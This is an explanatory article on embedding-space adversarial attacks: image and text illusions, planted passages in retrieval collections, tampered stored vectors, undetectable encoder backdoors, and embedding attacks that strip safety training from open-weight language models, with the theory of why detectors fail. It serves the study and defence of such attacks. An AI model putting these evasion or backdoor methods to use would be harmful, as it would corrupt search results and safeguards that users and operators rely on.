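# Embedding-space adversarial attacks and why experienced practitioners struggle to detect them

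## What an embedding is and where it can be attacked

Embedding-space adversarial attacks target machine-learning systems that compare inputs by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to an input so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. Image search, content filters, recommendation feeds and chatbots that look up documents all use encoders, and many of them make their final decision based only on how close two embeddings are. An attacker can exploit this by controlling which embedding an item gets, or by corrupting the encoder or the stored vectors. The item may still look ordinary to a person.

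### From inputs to vectors

An encoder takes a picture, a sentence or a sound and returns a vector of fixed length. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers for each passage, as Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, notes. A person can learn next to nothing from reading them. What carries the meaning is where the vector points relative to other vectors, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

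cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the sum of the products of matching entries.

The positions come from training. *Generative Models* (2026) sets out the procedure for CLIP, an encoder for images and text on which many later systems build. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, which fills an N × N table. For each picture the model has to pick out its own caption from the N on offer, and for each caption its own picture. If s(i, j) is the similarity of picture i to caption j, the penalty for picture i is

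−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sharpens the contrast. Lowering the penalty pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, hence the name contrastive training.

The penalty depends only on how the true caption's similarity compares with that of the other captions in the batch, so a fairly weak similarity is enough if the others are weaker still. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for ImageBind, an encoder that puts images, text, sound and other kinds of input into one space. The average cosine similarity was 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels, and 0.09 between photographs and randomly chosen labels. Because true matches are not especially close to each other, an attacker has plenty of room to get closer than a true match.

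Search is the simplest use. The system embeds the query, ranks the stored items by cosine similarity, and returns the top few. Classification can work the same way. The system embeds the names of the categories and gives each input the nearest name, without training for that task (zero-shot classification). Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a language model. The operator cuts a collection of documents into passages, embeds each passage and stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the same encoder embeds it, the database returns the passages with the nearest vectors, and the software pastes them into the language model's prompt. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, point out that the quality and safety of the answer therefore depend on a choice made only by comparing vectors. No step in the basic pipeline checks whether the nearest passage is true,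 or even whether it is about the question.

### How a small change alters the ranking

Suppose each vector had two entries instead of thousands. A user types a caption whose embedding is (1, 0). The matching photograph's embedding is (0.29, 0.96), and an unrelated photograph's is (0.09, 1.00). Each photograph's cosine with the caption is its first entry, so the matching photograph has the higher cosine, 0.29 compared with 0.09. These two cosines match the ImageBind averages. The matching photograph is about 73° from the caption, and the unrelated one is about 85° from it.

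Rotating the unrelated photograph's vector 13° towards the caption's moves it to (0.31, 0.95) and raises its cosine with the caption to 0.31, so the search returns it first. The vector has hardly moved, since the cosine between its old and new positions is 0.97.

In text search the gaps can be narrower. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took questions from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, kept those for which the correct passage ranked first, and measured how many degrees separated that passage from its closest competitor. The median gap was 5.2° with one encoder and 7.4° with another. For one question in twenty, the gap was below 0.6° with the first encoder and below 0.8° with the second. Some of these close competitors are near-copies of the correct passage, and swapping one for the other does no harm, so a narrow gap only sometimes gives an attacker an opening.

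Attackers can seldom change the embedding vector directly, so they change the input that the encoder turns into the vector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. Similarity is commonly defined by a perturbation bound, usually written ε, which is the most that any single value in the input may change. Colour values in an image commonly run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. Zhang and colleagues tried bounds from 1/255 to 32/255.

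Projected gradient descent is a standard way to search inside the bound. The program embeds the current picture and computes its distance from the target, for instance as 1 minus the cosine. It then calculates, for all pixel values at once, the direction in which a slight change would shrink that distance (the gradient), and changes the values accordingly. It moves any value that is now outside the bound back to the edge, which is the "projection", and repeats the cycle. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 cycles per item. Text is harder to attack this way because words change in jumps and the sentence must still make sense.

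Limiting how much each pixel can change does not guarantee that people won't notice the difference. Zhang and colleagues show that changes of the same maximum size can leave one picture looking the same but visibly alter another.

### Four points of entry

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, sorts threats by pipeline stage, and the same approach works for embedding systems in general. Attackers need different knowledge at each stage. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and black-box when the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and read the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to the target can also develop an attack on a similar public model, called a surrogate, and hope it works on the target too.

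Altering an input at the time of use needs the least access to the system's internals. The attacker submits a picture, recording or text adjusted so that its embedding lands near a target. In the cross-modal version, which Zhang and colleagues call an illusion, a picture's embedding can land near that of an unrelated sentence. The search is easiest with white-box access to the encoder, but Zhang and colleagues also used surrogate models, queries, and the two combined. The attacker need not know what the system does with the embedding, because the misplaced vector distorts the result of whatever task comes next. A user or reviewer who opens the item might notice the attack, as might an operator who runs a check on incoming items, but often nobody opens the item, as when an assistant processes email or software summarises a web page on someone's behalf.

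An attacker can instead plant a document in the collection that the system searches, written to rank high for certain questions. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as ways to do this. None of these requires access to the model's weights, the retriever's settings or the servers. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) assumes a somewhat stronger attacker, who supplies 0.1 to 5% of the incoming stream, can watch what the system retrieves and may tune the text against any simple admission check they know about. The text is readable, so wiki editors, content reviewers, users who see the quoted passage and operators who study retrieval logs could all notice it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, guidance from an open software-security community, recommends keeping such logs and auditing the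 collection regularly. The category remains in the 2026 edition of the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

An attacker can also compromise the encoder itself. NIST separates data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. Either can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker must interfere during training to plant the behaviour and during use to supply the trigger. Knowledge of the finished application matters much less, because many teams build on published encoders rather than pay to train their own. The people who collected the data or ran the training are best placed to notice the backdoor. A team that downloads the encoder and tests it on ordinary inputs may see it perform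 as advertised.

An attacker can change the stored vectors without changing the text or the encoder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study devices that work offline and receive their documents in signed packages. Embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes on the small computer they used, so publishers commonly ship the vectors along with the text. The signature doesn't show that a vector belongs to its text. A dishonest insider, or an outsider who has broken into the publishing process, can pair a harmless passage with a vector that makes it surface for the wrong questions. The attacker needs write access and the name of the embedding model, which is public in their scenario. Knowing the exact wording of users' questions helps, but a weaker version of the attack needs only other questions about the same passage. Reviewing the text won't reveal the attack, because the text is harmless. Someone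 could notice it only by recomputing the vector from the text and comparing the two, or by seeing odd passages in the search results.

### An attacker with a private copy

If a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, where no defender is present, and feed it vectors directly instead of words. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a distinct threat, called an "embedding space attack". The term is narrower there than in the literature on search and classification, because it refers to the vectors of individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The attacker adjusts these vectors by gradient steps until the model begins to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. There is no limit on the size of the perturbation, because there is no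 reviewer to fool. The resulting vectors correspond to no words and lie far from normal token vectors. They do not carry over directly to other models, whose embedding spaces differ.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft Prompt Threats* that the method removed the safety training of several open-weight models of the time more efficiently than retraining them. It also recovered some information that other researchers had tried to make a model forget. An anomaly detector, which flags embeddings far from a set of normal ones, would probably spot these vectors easily, but the attacker would be the one running it. The original developer has no logs and doesn't see the queries or outputs, so any protection has to be in place before release, through what the model has learned and the decision whether to publish its weights.

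### What a detector's numbers mean

For attacks that a defender could in principle see, research papers report standard figures such as the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. Neither is much use alone. For example, a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

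Most detectors give each item a suspicion score, and the operator picks the threshold. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal items score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

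A detector with a good AUC can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections when planted passages are rare. Suppose a company takes in a million passages, 100 of them planted, and runs a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 95 planted passages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so whoever reviews the alerts will open roughly a hundred harmless passages for every planted one. For this reason, a detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more useful to an operator than the AUC, and Wanger reports both.

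### Imperceptible, inlier, undetectable

Papers on these attacks often use the word "stealthy", which can refer to three different properties, and having one does not guarantee the others. An input is imperceptible if a person looking at it does not notice the change. An embedding is an inlier if it lies where normal embeddings lie, so tests for unusual points do not flag it. An attack is undetectable only relative to a specified detector, or class of detectors, that cannot tell it from normal cases.

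OWASP's guidance gives a low-tech example in which a job applicant hides an instruction to the screening software in a résumé, using white text on a white background. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but a tool that extracts the text and ignores the formatting picks it up.

In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the altered images look much like the originals, but their embeddings are fragile. When the researchers flipped, blurred or recompressed a clean image, the embedding stayed close to what it had been, with an average cosine of 0.88 on ImageBind. When they did the same to altered images, the average was only 0.37. Comparing an image with slightly changed copies of itself would therefore have exposed many of the altered ones, even where a person might see nothing. The researchers then designed a version of the attack to survive JPEG compression, which raised the average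 to 0.78, with values overlapping those of clean images. They report averages over 100 images and no detection rate, so a detector might still catch a fair number. Even so, this version was harder to detect, for reasons unrelated to whether a viewer could see the changes.

This last step is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector or defence it must get past. Adaptive attacks are the real test of a detector or defence. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and in one study, researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

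Wanger shows that a defender can catch malicious vectors even when they are inliers. The attacker is an insider who hides data in stored embeddings to smuggle it out. This aim differs from steering a search, but the detection problem is much the same. Wanger trained two common anomaly detectors on clean vectors. Isolation Forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, and One-Class SVM draws a boundary around normal data. The detectors caught noise strong enough to turn the vectors noticeably, with an AUC of at least 0.85, but did about as well as guessing when the vectors were rotated by small angles. Rotations that carried more hidden data were detectable, with an AUC of about 0.92 for One-Class SVM at 256 bytes. A provenance check does not depend on whether a vector looks normal, because it tests where an item came from and whether anyone has changed it. Wanger's version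 signs each vector when the system creates it, so any later change, however small, breaks the signature. It fails if the attacker holds the signing key or inserts the bad vector before signing.

### Two kinds of experienced practitioner

The claim that experienced practitioners miss these attacks also needs care, because "experienced practitioners" can mean two groups who see different things. The first is the engineers, operators and auditors who build or run the system. They can see logs, accuracy figures, alerts and, with some effort, the vectors, but they open only a tiny fraction of the inputs. The second is the domain experts who review inputs at work, such as radiologists reading scans or moderators judging posts. They see the input itself but usually don't know where its embedding lies relative to the others.

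NIST recounts a case from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Security analysts review the pages that the detector cannot classify with confidence. Researchers went through 4,600 such pages and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation, and an analyst can see such changes. But an analyst who may notice a blurred logo has no way to see that a harmless passage has a false vector. An engineer who recomputes vectors may catch the false vector but not the blurred logo. So a study in which radiologists miss altered scans does not establish whether the hospital's data team would have caught the same scans in its logs.

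## What theory says about hiding an attack among normal embeddings

An attacker who works through embeddings must move an item's vector to where it does damage while keeping it normal enough to pass the operator's checks. Mathematical results show how far these two aims conflict and which kinds of check could work in principle. Most of these results concern algorithms, and few bear on whether a person looking at the item would notice something wrong.

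### Why unrelated inputs can share a vector

An encoder discards most of the information in its input. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each has 32,768 bits. Possible pictures therefore outnumber possible embeddings by more than 2 to the power of a million, so huge numbers of pictures must collide, meaning that they share the same vector. Discarding some information is part of the encoder's purpose, since a photograph and its mirror image should get nearly the same vector.

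The counting argument holds for every encoder, but the colliding pictures could all be visual noise, as nearly all possible pictures are. The danger comes from training, which uses only the available pictures and captions and so puts little constraint on slightly altered pictures that no camera would take. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the cross-modal illusion, changed each colour value by at most 1/255. On ImageBind, this raised the average cosine similarity between the altered pictures and randomly chosen labels to 0.57, about twice the figure for true matches.

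A collision can also exist without anyone being able to find it. One example is a simple encoder that multiplies n pixel values by a fixed m × n table of random numbers, with m smaller than n. If pixels could take any value, linear algebra would give endless ways to change the pixels without changing the output. Real pixels take whole-number values, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) explains that very close collisions still exist in that case but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can compute them in a reasonable time. Whoever builds the encoder can arrange a shortcut, and a backdoor described below uses this.

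### Hubs

Some embeddings are close to many others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours, but in a high-dimensional space a few points, called hubs, have very high counts while many others have a count of zero.

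*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, explains the effect with a cloud of random points whose d coordinates each follow a standard bell curve. A typical point's squared distance from the centre is about d. The lines from the centre to any two random points are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the points is about 2d. A point slightly nearer the centre than average is therefore slightly nearer to almost every other point.

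The extreme case is a point placed exactly at the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, its squared distance to the other points is about 1,000, while the squared distance between ordinary points is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90. The central point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. In 10 dimensions, the squared distances are 10 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 9, so in a large collection many points have an ordinary neighbour closer than the centre. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the probability that the central point dominated rose from near 0 in 10 dimensions to 1.0 in 1,000.

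Systems that scale every embedding to length 1 have a version of the same problem. If the average of all the embeddings is a vector μ, the average cosine between an item v and the collection is v · μ. This is greatest when v points along μ, where it equals the length of μ. The average cosine between two random items is only the square of that length. If μ has length 0.7, the central item has an average cosine of 0.70 with the collection, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary item. Encoders tend to place their outputs in a narrow region, as *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) notes, so μ is usually well away from zero. In real text embeddings, *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* found that a single central point became less effective as the database grew, but points central to smaller clusters remained effective.

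An anomaly detector that flags distant points will miss a hub, because a hub is unusually close to everything. A detector that counts how often an item turns up in unrelated searches is more likely to catch it. But that detector must still separate planted hubs from natural ones, and removing the most central points only lets the next most central take their place, according to *GICDM*. An attacker can also aim a hub at one topic so that its overall count looks normal, as *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) points out. This geometry doesn't affect what a person sees when reading the document or looking at the picture.

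### The trade-off between reaching the target and looking normal

Attackers seldom know the exact words a user will type. A seller who wants a picture to appear in searches for handbags has to match many possible phrasings, and should also keep the picture's embedding near those of ordinary pictures to avoid detection. Zhifang Zhang, Jiahan Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, derived how these aims limit each other. They call the first generalizability and the second undetectability, and measure both by squared distance.

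The conflict arises from the modality gap. Image and text embeddings share one space but occupy separate regions of it, so an image embedding that moves towards the text region leaves the region where image embeddings normally lie. Contrastive training allows this gap because it rewards only relative closeness.

The theorem uses these symbols:

- v is the attacking item's embedding, which the attacker may place anywhere.
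- μ_S and μ_T are the average embeddings of normal items in the source modality (here, relevant pictures) and of the possible targets (here, the phrasings).
- Δ = μ_T − μ_S is the gap between the averages, and ||Δ|| is its length.
- σ_S and σ_T are the spreads, meaning the average squared distance of each group from its own average.
- β is the attacker's estimate of how large the average squared distance from v to normal pictures can be before the detector objects.

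The attacker wants the smallest average squared distance to the targets while keeping the average squared distance to normal pictures at or below β. For any group of vectors, the average squared distance from v equals the squared distance from v to the group's average plus the group's spread. The limit β therefore confines v to a ball around μ_S with radius √(β − σ_S). If β is smaller than σ_S, no position qualifies. Otherwise the best move is to go straight from μ_S towards μ_T and stop at the edge of the ball, or at μ_T if the ball reaches that far. The distance still to go is max{||Δ|| − √(β − σ_S), 0}, and so the best achievable average squared distance to the targets is

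(max{||Δ|| − √(β − σ_S), 0})² + σ_T

Suppose ||Δ|| = 0.8, σ_S = 0.2 and σ_T = 0.1.

| β | Radius of the ball | Distance still to go | Best average squared distance to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |

At β = 0.20 the attacker has to stay at the average picture. At 0.84 only the spread of the phrasings remains, which no single vector can remove. The middle row is the most worrying for a defender. Two normal pictures drawn at random are on average 2σ_S = 0.40 apart in squared distance, so an attacker at 0.36 is closer to the normal pictures than a normal picture usually is. A detector based on this measure couldn't block that position without flagging a large share of harmless pictures.

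A different detector might catch the same vector easily. If the spread of 0.2 were divided evenly over 1,000 directions, the standard deviation in each would be about 0.014, and a shift of 0.4 along the gap would be about 28 standard deviations. Real embeddings spread unevenly, so the true figure would differ, but a detector that checks each direction separately uses information that average distance hides. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues show that staying close to normal pictures also limits the scores from two common detectors, one based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and the other on principal component analysis. A vector with a limited score may still be flagged, however, and for Isolation Forest they offer only an intuition.

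The derivation also assumes the attacker can choose v directly, when a real attacker controls only pixels. The formula omits the perturbation bound ε, so there may be no permitted change to the picture that produces the ideal vector. If the encoder scales its outputs to length 1, normally no picture can produce that vector, because it lies on the line between two averages and therefore inside the unit sphere rather than on it. The attacker also has to guess β. In addition, a search engine ranks items by which is closest, and average squared distance captures that only roughly. The proxy attack that Zhifang Zhang and colleagues built from the two goals did work against several detectors, so the simplification seems to keep the main effect. The theorem applies to statistical detectors that rely on distance, but not to people, who see the picture and not v.

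### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. A classifier is robust on an input at distance r if it correctly labels everything within r of that input. A detector is robust at distance ε if it correctly labels the unaltered input and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and makes no more errors than the detector.

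The classifier runs the detector and uses the detector's label if it accepts the input. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed because the unaltered original is within that distance. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts an input it mislabels within that range, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

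Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Some normal inputs also fail this test, so the detector can lose accuracy on clean data.

Both constructions search a whole region around the input, which is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues for taking the theorem seriously anyway, because nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness and lack of training data seemed to be the tighter limit. An implausibly good detector should therefore arouse the same suspicion as an implausibly good classifier. Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond the best classifiers of the time. The results for one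 implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the record was 30%. The main cause was that most of the original evaluations used fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones.

A later paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), notes that the reduction doesn't carry over to arbitrary inputs and parties with limited computing power. For instance, a planted document need not be a small alteration of anything.

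Rui Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, found a fast way to detect small adversarial changes, with guaranteed detection of those that succeed. They use the margin, the difference between a classifier's top score and the runner-up. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast scores can change as the input changes. If a change of size at most ε changes an input's label, the changed input's margin can't exceed a fixed multiple of Lε. Rejecting every input with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack within ε, including adaptive ones.

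The detector also raises false alarms on normal inputs near a boundary. On one standard image classifier, the false-positive rate was 93.6% at ε = 0.5, where ε measures the total change to the picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Training on attacked images reduced the rate to 32.2%. For standard pre-trained networks, the researchers have to estimate L, and the formal guarantee covers only some of the attacks that the detector rejects. Their best-looking result, in which the detector caught every tested attack with a 3.6% false-positive rate, is for ε = 0.1. The weakest setting Tingwei Zhang and colleagues tried was a change of 1/255 per value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Applied to every value in a 224 × 224 picture, this makes a total change of about 1.5, which is 15 times too large for the guarantee.

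Tramèr's theorem applies to detectors, whatever statistics they use, but it doesn't show that people would fail to detect an attack. Tramèr treats human perception as evidence that robust classification is possible. A reviewer who recognises what a picture shows and can see the label the system gave it may catch the attack by noticing that the two don't match, even without perceiving any alteration.

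### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The results so far assume an honest encoder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest supplier could hide. In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and later sells applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request to guarantee approval. The bank won't find the backdoor by measuring accuracy on its own data, because applications altered in the right way are too rare to turn up there.

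In this work, a backdoor is undetectable if an auditor who receives a model cannot use any polynomial-time algorithm to tell whether its training was honest or backdoored, with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

If the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, the result applies to every classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supplier adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. When the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can sign, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. An auditor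 who reads the model's code might still notice the added component, because the method does not try to hide it.

If the auditor sees everything, including the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two much narrower classes of model. The first is random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer that multiplies the input by random weights and takes cosines. Training adjusts only the final layer. The supplier follows this procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution, so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term, which reverses the decision. Detecting the doctored weights would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as the worst cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The second class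 is networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The proof for this class assumes that sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a hidden direction of extra variation that involves only a few coordinates, is hard.

These proofs don't cover modern encoders. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs require a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model's weights follow no known distribution. An earlier extension by Kalavasis and colleagues covers arbitrary networks but depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in convolutional networks and transformers, but their undetectability is a conjecture.

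Bogdanov and colleagues provide the extension closest to embeddings. Their encoder has a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs into fewer values, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The supplier picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and draws the first layer so that it maps this pattern almost to zero. Adding the pattern to any picture then leaves the embedding almost unchanged. In a test with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, the planted pattern shrank to about 10⁻¹⁰. Without the secret, the best result from three search algorithms was 0.03.

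No test of the weights, however long it runs, can distinguish this encoder from one without the backdoor with an advantage much above √(m/n). The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, m is 256 and n is 784, so the square root is about 0.57, which rules out very little. They leave the precise figure for such cases to future work. The backdoor also gives less control than an illusion, because it makes a picture collide with an altered version of itself but doesn't pull it towards an unrelated caption.

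Bogdanov and colleagues also report that outsiders can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones provided by the key to the random Fourier features backdoor. The backdoor therefore gives the supplier no special power, even though nobody can detect it.

These theorems apply to statistical detectors and to engineers auditing a model, since any test an engineer can run is a computation of limited length. They don't cover knowledge of where the model came from. A client can guard against tampering by checking the training run, but Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the client must also check or supply the random numbers, because the supplier needs to tamper only with those. The proofs also don't limit what a domain expert might notice in an altered application or scan.

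### Too little robustness or too much invariance

Instead of detecting attacks, a defender could try to guarantee that small changes to an input have small effects. For an encoder, this would mean that any two inputs within δ of each other have embeddings within γ. Certified robustness provides proofs of this kind for classifiers, but Tingwei Zhang and colleagues argue that it may not stop attacks on embeddings.

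Their objection concerns the choice of δ. If δ is too small, an attacker can make a larger change that people still overlook, so the encoder is not robust enough. If δ is too large, the guarantee forces pictures of different things to have nearly the same embedding, so the encoder is too invariant. In their example, a change of more than 0.3 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves a picture looking similar, while another change of less than 0.3 makes it look different. No single δ handles both correctly. The argument is relevant to people as well as algorithms, because human judgement decides which pictures count as the same.

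The example rules out a perfect δ for one way of measuring change, but a modest δ can still be useful. The illusions Tingwei Zhang and colleagues tested used changes of at most 32/255, or about 0.13, so a certificate at that level would have constrained all of them. It would also need a very small γ, because a certificate that allows a vector to move further than the gap to its competitor still allows the attack. In text search, turning a vector by a few degrees is often enough to change the ranking.

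A client may want to certify that small input changes don't alter the decisions of a model someone else trained. If the model could contain an undetectable backdoor triggered by such changes, no efficient and reliable certifier can approve the honestly trained versions. It would have to reject the backdoored versions, and so it would distinguish them from the honest ones. But if a network's design lets anyone prove that small changes don't affect its decisions, nobody can hide a backdoor in it that works through changes that small.

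Some methods try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that averages a model's output over copies of the input with random noise added, which cancels changes much smaller than the noise. A supplier who knows the size of the noise can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes later work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that removes backdoors from a finished model by processing it. This method works, for example, when the uncorrupted classifier is a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, both far simpler than an image encoder.

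Even a perfect certificate against small changes would not rule out the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. The backdoor gives substantially different inputs embeddings that are close together, while the certificate only limits how far a small change to an input can move its embedding.

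## Experiments with altered images, sounds and texts

In experiments, small changes to a real image or recording can move its embedding almost anywhere. Simple detectors catch most of these attacks when they aren't designed to evade detection, but far fewer when they are. Attacks that swap words in a text are weaker and easier to detect.

### Imitating another picture's representation

The first adversarial examples aimed to change a classifier's final label. Sabour and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the numbers inside the network instead. They altered a source picture until an intermediate layer gave almost the same output for it as for a second picture, the guide, which showed something else. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states the problem as finding the picture I that minimises

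||φ(I) − φ(G)||²

where φ(I) is the layer's output for I, and G is the guide. No pixel of I may differ from the source by more than a fixed amount δ. The formula contains no label, so the attacker needs only a guide picture and access to the network. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, the researchers also turned the altered representations back into pictures, and the results resembled the guides.

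Defenders responded with tests for altered inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past ten of these tests, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted. Attackers usually do this by adding a penalty for high suspicion scores to the attack's objective, so that they search for inputs that both produce a wrong answer and receive a low suspicion score.

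### Cross-modal illusions

Sabour and colleagues needed a guide picture. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose a target in another modality, such as a sentence. Their objective is to find the change δ to picture x that minimises

1 − cos(θ_image(x + δ), θ_text(y))

where y is the target sentence and the two θs are the encoders for images and text. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, which is convenient because encoders for different modalities can scale their outputs differently.

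The researchers paired 100 pictures with randomly chosen labels and altered the pictures to make a zero-shot classifier assign those labels. When each colour value could change by up to 16/255, they succeeded with all 100 on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another encoder for images, text and sound. The average cosine similarity to the target on ImageBind was 0.96, more than three times the figure for true matches. Even changes of 1/255 worked for 93% of pictures on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. The classifiers gave unaltered pictures their correct labels less often, 67% of the time with ImageBind and 27% with AudioCLIP.

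For sound, the size of the change mattered more. At the smallest limit tested, 13% of altered recordings fooled classification on ImageBind, and all of them did at ten times that limit.

The attack can also affect systems that use the embeddings. When the researchers fed the altered pictures' embeddings to an image generator, 64% of the generated images matched the attacker's target, while only 42% of images generated from unaltered pictures matched the original label. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports mixed results from an attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images in words. The attack distorted the visual representations of 200 photographs by a similar amount, but for some photographs the language model suppressed the distortion and wrote a correct description. Success rates measured on embeddings can therefore overstate an attack's effect on such systems.

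A second, unrelated model might also expose an illusion. An ordinary image classifier correctly labelled 85% of the original pictures and 77% of the altered ones, and it gave none of the altered ones the attacker's label. An operator who compared its results with the encoder's would often see a conflict, although the attacker could try to fool both models at once. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues made pictures to fool two public encoders of different designs, and these also fooled ImageBind every time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time. ImageBind and AudioCLIP are both related to the public encoders, which probably helped.

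In one team's tests, pictures made using a single encoder hardly ever worked on an encoder with a different design. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 25% to 35% for illusions made on one encoder and tested on another, including encoders with different designs. The two teams used different settings, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Amazon's Titan was the only commercial encoder in the original experiments, and outsiders could use it only by paying for queries. The researchers began with pictures that fooled open models and refined them using Titan's outputs. This produced the attacker's label for 42% of 50 pictures, compared with 30% with queries alone. With so few pictures, the combined method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%. Each attack took about 18,000 queries on average and cost about a dollar. A provider that looked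 for thousands of near-identical pictures from one account might notice the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists the shared embedding space as a critical vulnerability.

### Compression and altered copies

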